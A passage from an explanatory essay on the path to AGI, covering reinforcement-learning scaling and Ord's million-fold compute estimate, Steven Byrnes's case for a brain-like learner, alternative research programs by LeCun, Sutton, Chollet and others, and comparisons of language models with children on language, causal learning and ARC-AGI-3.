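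He draws on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), which describes how companies spend the money. They pay doctors and people with PhDs to write questions and worked answers aimed at particular abilities, and they buy replicas of sites like Airbnb and Amazon, often accurate to the pixel, for models to practice in. Scale AI and Surge AI, two of the suppliers, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Millidge compares this to the era of expert systems, when programmers interviewed specialists and coded their knowledge as rules. Now specialists supply examples, and companies train models on them. The need for so much specially made training material made Millidge expect AGI somewhat later, since a system with the core of human learning shouldn't require it.

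Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence that data mattered more than better methods, and proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data to see which change helps more. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a small version of this test. Moving from 2019 data to 2025 data improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in computing power would, while moving from the 2019 design to the 2025 one was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase. This supports Millidge's view of pretraining, at least for small models on fairly easy tests. It provides little evidence about expert systems, because the newer data were mostly better selections of web pages and included no expert-written answers or practice environments.

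One reply to the dilemma is that even an excellent learner should not have to learn Excel a million times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model to use a spreadsheet costs $20 million, while learning on the job costs $50 in computing per customer. With a million customers, learning on the job would cost $50 million, so training once and copying the result is cheaper. For a filing system that only one office uses, learning on the job would be cheaper.

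Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but answers that people underestimate how much of a job consists of skills specific to one company, as with the biologist's slides. He is probably right, but conceding the point about common tools weakens his inference from the spending. A company that expected its models to learn well in two years would still have reason to pay for spreadsheet practice today, if only because it has a product to sell in the meantime. The other half of the dilemma still holds, because training a model once and copying it doesn't help with the red folder.

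In a more ambitious reply, Amodei says the environments are meant to teach models to generalize, not to cover every skill, just as nobody expects pretraining to cover every possible sentence. The first GPT model learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did not do well on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could continue a list of house sizes and prices, doing a rough linear regression that nobody had taught it. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way as it spreads from math contests to code and then to many other tasks. If he is right, a model that practiced on Excel and a thousand other programs would also learn to use programs it had never seen.

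If he is right, the dilemma rests on the mistaken assumption that models learn from an environment only what is in it. The jump in scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games during 2026 fits his account, but developers may well have trained on similar games, and they don't publish lists of their environments. The uneven results on Epoch's tasks suggest that the skills carried over so far don't include picking up an employer's taste.

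### Why pretraining had a clear trend

Patel also accuses supporters of using the prestige of pretraining to justify their hopes for reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the penalty for wrong predictions follows a smooth curve called a power law: each tenfold increase in computing lowers the penalty by about the same percentage. If that percentage were 11%, two tenfold increases would lower the penalty by about 21%. Researchers could measure the curve on small models and use it to predict a large model's penalty before paying to train it.

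Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* that reinforcement learning lacks two things that made this possible in pretraining. Pretraining text stays the same, whereas a model in reinforcement learning produces its own experience, which changes as the model improves. The pretraining penalty also has a fixed mathematical meaning, while people design rewards by rule of thumb. For example, if a model earns a reward only when it files ten documents without an error, raising its accuracy per document from 80% to 95% raises its success rate from 11% to 60%, so steady improvement in the skill produces a sharp jump in the reward.

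Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem in two video-game environments by ranking agents against one another, as chess ratings do. The ratings rose predictably as computing increased a hundredfold, although the raw scores did not. But in one of the games, the best model size did not grow steadily with computing, and they argue that some environments may have no scaling law.

For LLMs, a public curve did exist when Patel wrote that there was no well-fitted trend. Two months earlier, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had trained a model on math problems, fitted a curve to the first 50,000 hours of chip time, and correctly predicted the results up to 100,000. Their formula for the share of problems solved is

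R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the amount of computing used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the share of problems solved at the start, A is the ceiling on that share, C_mid is the amount of computing that yields half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The paper's best method had a ceiling of 0.61. If a model started at 0.20 and B were 1, it would solve about 41% of problems at C_mid, 57% with ten times as much computing, and just under 61% with a hundred times as much, so the last tenfold increase would add less than four percentage points.

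The curve researchers eventually found for reinforcement learning is less encouraging than the one for pretraining because it flattens out. But it holds only for one model and one set of training problems, and developers can change both. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 just by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a larger model in their study matched and then passed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

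Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured how pretraining and reinforcement learning interact. They pretrained small models on human chess games and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. Models with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning and ended up better. A math model showed the same pattern. As the total training budget grew, the best share to spend on reinforcement learning also grew, from 5% to 32% for one small model. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning brought out correct moves that the model had almost never tried before, though it also reinforced some wrong ones. These results support the case for extending language models, since more pretraining made later reinforcement learning more productive. However, the main experiments were limited to chess and used models hundreds of times smaller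 than the leading ones.

### Ord's million-fold estimate

Patel cites Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning would need about 1,000,000 times as much computing to deliver a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ord based the estimate on charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models o1 and o3.

1. Letting o1 think for 100 times as long raised its score on AIME, a math contest, from about 20% to 80%.
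2. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. The slope is roughly half as steep, so a rise from 20% to 80% would take 100 × 100, or 10,000 times as much. The o3 chart agrees, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.
3. Each step from one GPT generation to the next used about 100 times as much pretraining. Other researchers estimate that matching such a step by longer thinking takes about 1,000 times as much thinking.
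4. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking does. A thousand is three of them, so reinforcement learning needs six, which is a million.

Companies had accepted this poor return because they started with very little reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues estimated that R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Multiplying that share by ten would raise total training compute by only a third. Once the two stages use equal compute, as a chart from xAI suggested they did for Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord calculated that a million-fold increase from there would mean replacing each chip in xAI's data center with five new data centers of the same size. He expected perhaps one more cheap jump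 after GPT-5.

The estimate of a million is sensitive to its inputs. OpenAI left the numbers off the computing axis of the o1 charts, so Ord had to estimate the scale, and the main slope comes from one math contest. One of the two estimates behind step 3 comes from a study of programs that play board games. If reinforcement learning needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases as thinking, instead of twice as many, the result would be about 32,000. That would still be far too expensive, so Ord's conclusion holds without the exact figure, though it assumes that methods stay as they were. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* objects that there is little data and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

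### What happened in 2026

Ord was right that the period when developers could scale up reinforcement learning with little extra compute was ending. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, multiplied the reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model by 20 and used more compute for it than for pretraining the underlying model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Because reinforcement learning now accounts for more than half of the model's training compute, a further tenfold increase in it would multiply the total by more than 5.5.

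Yet progress continued, as the steep rises on ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index show. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as the year before. No company can have increased its computing power a million-fold in that time. Either reinforcement learning became much more efficient than Ord's charts implied, or the gains came mostly from other sources.

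Each of these causes has some support. AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute major gains to the growth of reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* gives it less credit, concluding that it probably made progress in 2025 somewhat faster than the trend without breaking the trend. Brockman was looking forward to a new pretrained model, code-named Spud, that drew on about two years of research. The companies have not published the figures that would show how much each cause contributed, and nobody can tell whether Fable 5.2 is one or two GPT-sized steps above the models Ord studied.

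Ord's estimate therefore holds up best as a measure of how much computing power it takes to improve LLMs using the methods of 2024 and 2025 and changing nothing else. It does not set a limit on what LLMs could become, and there is no sign in 2026 that they have reached one. But it does make Amodei's bet on generalization more important. When reinforcement learning took very little computing power, a company could train one skill after another and see what carried over. Now that it takes much more, training in each environment has to improve the model at tasks that environment was not built for.

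## The case for building a human-like learner from scratch

People already carry skills over to new work in the way Amodei hopes LLMs will. Steven Byrnes illustrates the gap between people and LLMs with the example of running a restaurant. He expects that an LLM developer who wanted an AI to do this would gather emails and files from successful restaurateurs, or build a simulated restaurant for the model to practice in. Restaurant owners don't learn the business that way. Similarly, a person steering an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets noticeably better within a few hours, without needing a research project first.

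Byrnes concludes that neither people nor AIs should have to do this development work for each job, because one good design would learn whatever job it was given. He has made an unusually detailed case that such a design exists and that people could find it, and unlike Amodei and Brockman, he has no product that depends on his being right. He hopes people won't find the design soon, because he thinks nobody yet knows how to make it safe.

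### Byrnes's argument from the brain

Groups of people build companies that take in a billion dollars a year without a higher intelligence assigning tasks or keeping the project on course. When Byrnes wrote his main essay on this in 2025, AI systems needed people to do that for them. Most employees need a manager too, as one commenter replied, but those managers are also human.

Humans developed farming, science and spacecraft with the same brain design. Natural selection shaped that design for life on the African savannah, where being able to build rockets gave no advantage, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Byrnes infers that the brain has no parts specialized for engineering and must have a general way of learning things that our ancestors never encountered.

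The human genome has limited room to describe a brain. Its roughly 25,000 genes must also specify the rest of the body. It is about three billion letters long, and each letter is one of four, so it holds two bits per letter, or about 750 megabytes. An adult brain has around 100 trillion connections. The genome can't list them individually, so it must give rules for growing a brain and for changing it with experience.

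This limit still allows a complicated algorithm, because 750 megabytes could hold more than ten million lines of computer code. Better evidence for a simple algorithm comes from the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles most complex thought. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and its structure is broadly similar across areas, including those for sight and speech. Byrnes thinks the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated throughout and starting from random settings.

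However, the learner may need a complicated system to guide what it learns. In Byrnes's theory, which Adam Marblestone describes in Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, the hypothalamus and brainstem form a mostly hardwired "steering subsystem" that guides the cortex's learning by rewarding warmth, play and company, among other things. Other circuits learn to predict these innate reactions, of which there may be hundreds or thousands, and so connect them to ideas that evolution could not have hardwired, such as embarrassment in front of an admired colleague. A 2023 survey of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as the theory would predict. If people need all of this to become competent adults, researchers who understood the cortex would still have a lot left to build. Byrnes thinks a much simpler version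 would be enough for intelligence alone, and that the hard part is giving the learner good motives.

He next claims that LLMs lack this algorithm. He thinks their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text, which gives them human knowledge quickly but no clear way to go beyond it. When someone says something puzzling, a listener notices and asks what they meant, whereas an LLM in pretraining learns to say what the speaker would say. Byrnes also points out that deaf children created Nicaraguan Sign Language among themselves without a grammatical language to copy, whereas an LLM that had never seen language would not start producing grammar.

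A commenter countered with a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which neural networks that had to cooperate in a simulated world developed a simple code with interpretable symbols. The networks learned from reward and had no text to imitate. The experiment fits Byrnes's complaint about imitation, but it also suggests that ordinary neural networks can overcome the problem. LLMs now receive a great deal of training by reward too. In his 2025 essay, Byrnes says he doesn't believe such training will be enough, but he doesn't defend that view there. His main argument, made elsewhere, is about what a model with fixed weights can learn.

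The last argument is that progress could be sudden. Byrnes compares a brain-like system to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero had no human games to copy, so it had to work its way up to the level of a skilled person, but it then needed little further development to go far beyond it. A brain-like system would likewise look worse than an LLM for most of its development, and few people would pay attention. Byrnes thinks that by the time it could do valuable work that LLMs couldn't, it would be at most two years from superintelligence, and might get there in the same training run. He estimates that this last stretch would take at most 30 person-years of work, compared with millions in the scenario *AI 2027*.

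Byrnes defends this by arguing that progress would be gradual only if some obstacle left the system good enough to be impressive, kept it from surpassing people, and took years to remove. He can't think of such an obstacle, but that is weak evidence about a machine nobody has designed. A commenter who had spent years in a laboratory that modeled the cortex expected such systems to work badly for a good while before they worked well. Byrnes agreed, but said this period is already under way, in the small models that researchers publish and hardly anyone uses.

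In *My AGI safety research*, posted on December 4, Byrnes (2026) still describes the brain's learning algorithm as different from LLMs and more powerful.

### How much computing it might need

If the brain runs the algorithm, the brain's computation roughly indicates how much a machine would need. The earlier estimate of 3 × 10²³ operations for a human lifetime matches a brain doing the equivalent of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. Nobody knows the brain's speed to within a factor of ten, so the total could easily be far too high or too low. That much computation would have cost $200,000 in 2025, which many university departments could raise. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 70 times the lifetime estimate.

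The commenter who made the estimate was answering people who see no reason to expect a new kind of AI soon. Researchers have only recently been able to afford many experiments on this scale, so the field's long failure before then is weaker evidence about its prospects now. Even allowing for this and the growth in AI research, the commenter put the chance of success within ten years at no more than about 25%.

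Byrnes's own guess is lower. He thinks a single consumer graphics card could train AGI from scratch and run it at human speed. He also expects training to need a thousandth of the computation that LLMs used in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training computation is 2 × 10²² operations, which would cost about $13,000 at the commenter's price. A card doing 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need more than six years to finish them. Byrnes expects training on one card to take many months, so he must have an even smaller total in mind. He thinks that in practice researchers would use about ten data-center chips and finish in weeks.

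Another commenter objected that the system wouldn't fit in a consumer graphics card's memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion connections needs a one-byte weight, the system needs 100,000 gigabytes, while a top consumer card has about 32. For Byrnes to be right, a computer would have to store what those connections hold about 3,000 times more compactly. That is possible, since much of the brain's wiring may exist to compensate for slow, noisy cells, but Byrnes is guessing about an algorithm he can't yet describe.

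Researchers can have affordable computing and still lack the right algorithm. GPT-3's training in 2020 used about 3 × 10²³ operations, almost exactly the lifetime estimate, and the resulting model wrote fluently but could not have done the clerk's job for even a week. Ajeya Cotra raised a similar objection when she estimated how much computing AGI might require. If a lifetime's worth were enough, developers could quite possibly have trained a world-changing AI for less than DeepMind spent in 2019 on AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*. Byrnes answers in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* that the brain uses a fundamentally different type of algorithm, so there is no reason to expect its abilities to depend on computing in the same way as those of deep neural networks. In his view, the hardware was probably sufficient years ago, but people had no suitable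 algorithm to run on it.

### What other proponents would change

Several well-known researchers agree that LLMs lack something basic but disagree about what it is. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, would change what the system predicts. He left Meta in late 2025, after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, to build "world models". Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers LLMs a dead end. According to Fortune (2025), he wants systems that understand physics, keep a persistent memory and plan complex actions.

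His method is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA turns each part of a video into a list of numbers that summarizes it, and learns to predict the summary of a missing part from the summaries of the rest. Because it doesn't have to predict every pixel, it can ignore details like the flutter of individual leaves. If every summary were identical, every prediction would be perfect, so the training needs a safeguard that keeps the summaries informative. To plan, the system predicts the result of each of several possible actions and picks the one whose result is closest to the goal.

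At Meta in 2025, LeCun's group trained such a model on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms could then usually pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new laboratories. This was good evidence that the method works for simple physical tasks, but the model was trained on far more hours of video than the roughly 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes later preprints from LeCun's circle, released in late May, that supported JEPA's training target but reported that current models are still brittle.

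His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), is well funded. It raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion when it was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Its original target was about $586 million. The company has promised systems that predict the consequences of actions, according to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. In September 2026, an AMI vice president said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The company had explored work in manufacturing and medicine with partners.

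Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, wants to build an agent that learns from the results of its own actions throughout its life. LLM developers often cite his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", in which he argued that simple general methods with enormous computing power beat handcrafted ones. But Sutton told Patel in 2025 that LLMs are on the wrong path, because they learn what people would say and never find out what actually happens. He thinks understanding how a squirrel learns would take researchers most of the way to human intelligence.

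Sutton's group at the University of Alberta showed in *Nature* in 2024 that ordinary neural networks are badly suited to continual learning. When the researchers trained a network on thousands of image-recognition tasks in succession, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a far simpler model's. Repeatedly resetting a small number of its least-used units kept it able to learn. This is an advance on one part of the problem, though classifying images is far short of what a squirrel can do. Sutton has also worked with Keen Technologies, a small company founded by the programmer John Carmack, which raised $20 million in 2022.

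François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize, thinks intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and he would have systems store those skills as programs. In 2025 he and Mike Knoop started a laboratory called Ndea to work on program synthesis, in which a system looks for a short program that accounts for all of the few examples it is given. From three misfiled letters, it might find the rule that anything from a lawyer goes in the red folder, which it could then apply without further practice.

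Searching for the right program is difficult because there are so many possible programs. With 100 basic operations available at each step, there are 10²⁰ programs of ten steps. Chollet plans to have a neural network suggest promising operations. If it narrowed the choice to three at each step, only 59,049 programs would remain. But this works only if the network's suggestions are good and someone has supplied suitable basic operations, which are hard to list for a task like judging whether a chart looks cluttered. LLMs' rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 also weaken his claim that learning new tasks efficiently requires a different foundation.

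Chollet blames the industry for slow progress on alternatives. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeats his claim that OpenAI set AGI back by five to ten years, because it led the leading laboratories to stop publishing their research and because excitement about LLMs drew attention away from everything else. The second reason was less persuasive by 2026, when LeCun could raise a billion dollars without a product. It also fits poorly with Byrnes's view that the decisive work needs a few chips and some good ideas.

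Ilya Sutskever and Jerry Tworek helped create the methods they now find insufficient. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion by April 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion. He told Patel that November that models generalize dramatically worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. That student beats one who practices for 100 hours, but the one who practices less has a much better future in the field. A teenager, by contrast, can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone designing a reward. Sutskever said he had ideas about the missing principle but would not describe them, so outsiders have little to judge them by except his record.

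Jerry Tworek led work on OpenAI's reasoning models, the most successful use of reinforcement learning in LLMs. After leaving in January 2026, he complained that when a model fails at something, it has no good way to learn from the failure and get unstuck. His new company, Core Automation, plans to develop learning algorithms beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and designs that scale better than transformers, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. Sacra's *Core Automation* reports that it raised $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion and by May was discussing another $300 million to $500 million at about $4 billion. Investors were funding a plan and a team, since the company had not announced a new algorithm. It also intends to begin by automating its own research with AI agents, so it is betting on current models as well as a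 new kind of learner.

### Why nobody has found it already

One objection is that, with so much money at stake, researchers might have been expected to find a much better method by now. Byrnes concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely arrive in a sudden breakthrough that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, and a baseball bat with its weight moved toward the part that hits the ball. These show that people can overlook simple ideas, but hardly anyone was looking for a better suitcase compared with the thousands of highly paid researchers looking for better AI.

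Nuclear chain reactions are a closer match. Nobody could have produced one before physicists understood the nucleus, however much money was available, and a similar gap in the understanding of learning could be holding AI back. If so, the wait is harder to predict, because it depends on a discovery in basic science.

Neuroscientists have spent decades and billions of dollars studying the cortex without finding its algorithm. Byrnes treats their failure as proof that something important remains to be discovered. A commenter drew the more comforting conclusion that if LLMs stall, nothing suggests the world is one insight away from AGI. Both inferences are reasonable, because a living brain shows that a solution exists but not how close anyone is to finding it. Byrnes adds that once researchers understand the brain in outline, they can use some 100,000 existing papers about its details. Those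 papers would speed up the work after that breakthrough but do little to make it happen sooner.

Finding the algorithm may not be enough. One critic argued that a human brain is useless without 5 to 15 years of upbringing, and that many people with little schooling are brilliant but no feral children are. A correct simulation of the cortex could therefore look like a failure because nobody had raised it properly. Byrnes agreed that someone would have to give the system a suitable environment, but thought this would be easy. He suggested existing practice worlds where it could stack blocks, plus free access to the internet, especially YouTube. Curious children teach themselves a great deal from libraries and websites, but only after years among adults who talk to them.

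### What rival designs and the brain itself suggest

Researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, which perform about as well. One of Byrnes's critics concluded that they all share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) provide some support. They analyzed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that differences in training compute explained 80–90% of the performance differences at the frontier.

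We can infer little from this evidence about a system that learns in a fundamentally different way, because the rival designs usually learn to predict the next token, as transformers do, and the 809 models were all LLMs. Another commenter suggested that the limit lies in the approach they share. If so, all of them would run into it.

The history of LLMs is also relevant to whether progress would be sudden. Several estimates agree that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, apparently because of many small improvements. Byrnes examines these estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), and he has since argued that the popular story of a long series of improvements is somewhat misleading. To the extent that the story is true, he thinks it reflects LLMs' dependence on huge amounts of data and computing, which a brain-like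 system would not share.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested part of that account. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed important innovations from small models, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. They traced most of the gain they could explain to the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. That supports Byrnes's view that one design change can matter more than years of refinement. It is less encouraging for researchers with a single graphics card, because an experiment on a small model would have shown only a fraction of the transformer's advantage.

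The brain may also have more in common with LLMs than Byrnes allows. A book extract in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, argues that predicting one step at a time teaches LLMs so much that it would be surprising if brains did not do it too. A transformer takes in a long text at once, with the words laid out side by side. *Thinking about Thinking* (2025) proposes that brains achieve the same thing by other means, and that traveling waves of activity in the cortex might keep recent events available over time. Slashdot's *How Much Do AI Models Resemble a Brain?* describes research that found strong correlations between the signals inside language models and those in the brain's language network.

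Such correlations compare two systems that have already learned a language, so they don't show that both learned it the same way. A child hears far fewer words than an LLM is trained on. Byrnes can accept the resemblance and still maintain that the learning algorithms differ. But the resemblance does weaken any argument that LLMs must be on the wrong track because they are nothing like a brain.

Other critics think the human brain is a fairly standard primate brain, about three times the expected size, and that humans also have a longer childhood. If so, chimpanzees have much the same learning algorithm as people but don't develop science. Scale, upbringing and inherited culture would have to explain the difference, and those are closer to what LLM developers already provide through computing power and human text.

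Marblestone accepts much of Byrnes's picture of the brain but disagrees about what AI is missing. In Asterisk, he argues that AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but neglected the training signal, meaning what the system is rewarded or penalized for. One of Byrnes's commenters similarly thought that LLMs already resemble the cortex but lack a counterpart to the regions beneath it, so AGI would probably be an LLM with "extra stuff stapled to" it. If they are right, studying the brain could still supply the missing idea, but developers could add it to a trained language model instead of starting from scratch.

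## How far language models fall short of children as learners

Patel's doubts about automated researchers and Byrnes's case for a brain-like design both start from the observation that children learn better than LLMs. Learning involves several abilities, and researchers can measure at least four of them separately: learning a language from limited input, picking up a new concept from one or a few examples, finding out what causes what by exploring, and acquiring physical skills. LLMs are very far behind in some of these, but on one well-known test of exploration the gap almost closed during 2026.

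### The words a child hears

*AI Learning Efficiency*, an undated essay on a Wellesley College website, makes a deliberately high estimate of how much language a child hears. It supposes that someone talks to the child at 100 words a minute, 12 hours a day, until the age of four:

100 × 60 × 12 × 365 × 4 ≈ 105 million words

The author, who has a four-year-old, thinks the real number is at least 10 to 100 times smaller.

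The leading American companies don't publish how much text they use to train their models, but Alibaba's Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025, was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times as many as a child would have heard after 100 million words. For a child who had heard only 10 million, it would be 2.7 million times as many.

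The computer scientist Alona Fyshe gives a much lower ratio in *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies* (2025). She writes that LLMs train on more than a trillion words, 1,000 times as many as a typical 13-year-old has experienced. But that would mean the teenager had taken in about a billion words, or 290 words a minute for 12 hours a day since birth. Few people talk that fast, and 100 million words is a more realistic total for that age.

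All these ratios exaggerate how much text a model needs to learn a language, because most of the 27 trillion words teach it things children don't usually know, such as tax law and Python. A better test is to give a model only as many words as a child hears.

The BabyLM Challenge has done this since 2023. Competitors train a model on fewer than 100 million words in one track and fewer than 10 million in another (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, 2026). The fourth edition adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026).

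The models come close to people on grammar. One of the challenge's tests, BLiMP, pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, rated the correct sentence as more probable about 86% of the time after training on 100 million words and 81% after 10 million. Individual people give the expected answer about 89% of the time. But on a test of simple facts about the physical and social world, GPT-BERT scored only 58% even after training on 100 million words, and guessing would score 50%.

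GPT-BERT, a close relative of ordinary LLMs, learns much of grammar from only millions of tokens. The Wellesley essay therefore goes too far, at least for grammar, when it calls the LLM approach "fundamentally incompatible" with learning language from so little text. The larger gap is in knowledge of the things words describe, which a child gains partly by means other than language.

The competition also gives models some help that children don't get. Models may go over the text ten times, with no limit on computing power, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). The 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, with a method that adjusted which words to hide during training. Only 39% of the text in the first edition resembled what children hear, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), and the rest included Wikipedia.

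Children and models also learn words in different orders. Fyshe describes how babies first learn words that matter in their lives, like "mommy" and "bottle", while language models first learn the most frequent ones, like "on" and "his". A model can therefore reach a child's level of grammar without learning the language as a child does.

### Finding out what makes a machine work

Psychologists have used a machine to study how children learn about causes. It turns on when certain objects, called blickets, are on top of it. The child has to work out which objects are blickets, and whether any one of them turns the machine on (an OR rule) or they must be on it together (an AND rule).

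*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) notes that children sometimes learn the abstract rule better than adults do. In a 2014 experiment by Christopher Lucas and colleagues, four- and five-year-olds who had seen that the machine needed two objects applied that rule to new objects. Adults tended to keep assuming that one was enough, perhaps because most switches they had used worked that way.

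LLMs make the same mistake as adults. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which LLMs reliably found OR rules but failed on AND rules. They seem to have picked up adults' expectations from adults' writing. These expectations usually help, but they could hinder a search for a new learning algorithm, where the usual assumptions may be the problem.

Language models fall short partly because they look for evidence that confirms their guesses. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), the models that did this less solved the blicket task more often. The paper also tested a prompt called Think-in-Opposites to counter this tendency, but it had much less effect on models that answered without reasoning first.

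In 2023, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik ran the best-known experiment comparing LLMs directly with children. They gave 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and several LLMs problems about unusual uses of objects. In one problem, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Children chose the useful object about 85% of the time, adults about 96%, and GPT-4 about 76%.

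GPT-4 is more than three years old, and Fable 5.2 could probably answer such questions easily. The 2026 studies of causal exploration tested newer models, but they are weak evidence of how those models compare with children. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, for example, let adults test any combination of objects and stop when they had seen enough. It then gave LLMs the same tasks, but it did not test children.

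These experiments also tell the participant what to find out, whereas babies decide for themselves what deserves attention. In a study of 144 babies described in an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the babies looked longer at unfamiliar animated animals than at ones they had seen many times, much as a mathematical model of sensible exploration predicted. An LLM can explore very well once it has a task, but we can infer less from that about what it would choose to learn.

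### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize's tests measure how well a system learns from very few examples. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the player must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. People take about five minutes per puzzle on average. The best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by December 2025 scored 37.6%. Eleven months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

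Some of this improvement probably came from practice on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colors although the prompt had not mentioned it. If a model has trained on millions of similar puzzles, it has much less to learn from the examples in front of it.

ARC-AGI-3 makes this harder by using private games designed to differ from the public ones. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has a handful of possible actions, but gets no instructions. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best AI in a 2025 preview was a small image-processing network trained by reinforcement learning, which scored 12.58%. When the full test came out in March 2026, every leading LLM scored below 1%. The table shows later results.

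| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the July score for Opus 5. Faisal (2026) gives the standard scores for November in *ARC Prize 2026*, an account of the year-end results. Mowshowitz had earlier put Fable 5.2 at 79%.

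Each level's score depends on how few actions the model takes compared with people, and later levels count for more, with weights of 1 to 5 in a five-level game. A model that finishes the first four levels and fails the last can score at most 10/15, or 67%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the score. The score measures how much experience a player needs, which is close to sample efficiency.

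The human baseline for each level is demanding because it comes only from people who completed that level. A typical person would not finish every game. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve them all uses a more lenient standard, which is that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game finished it.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra on the adapted setup took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model had figured out how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could solve the games.

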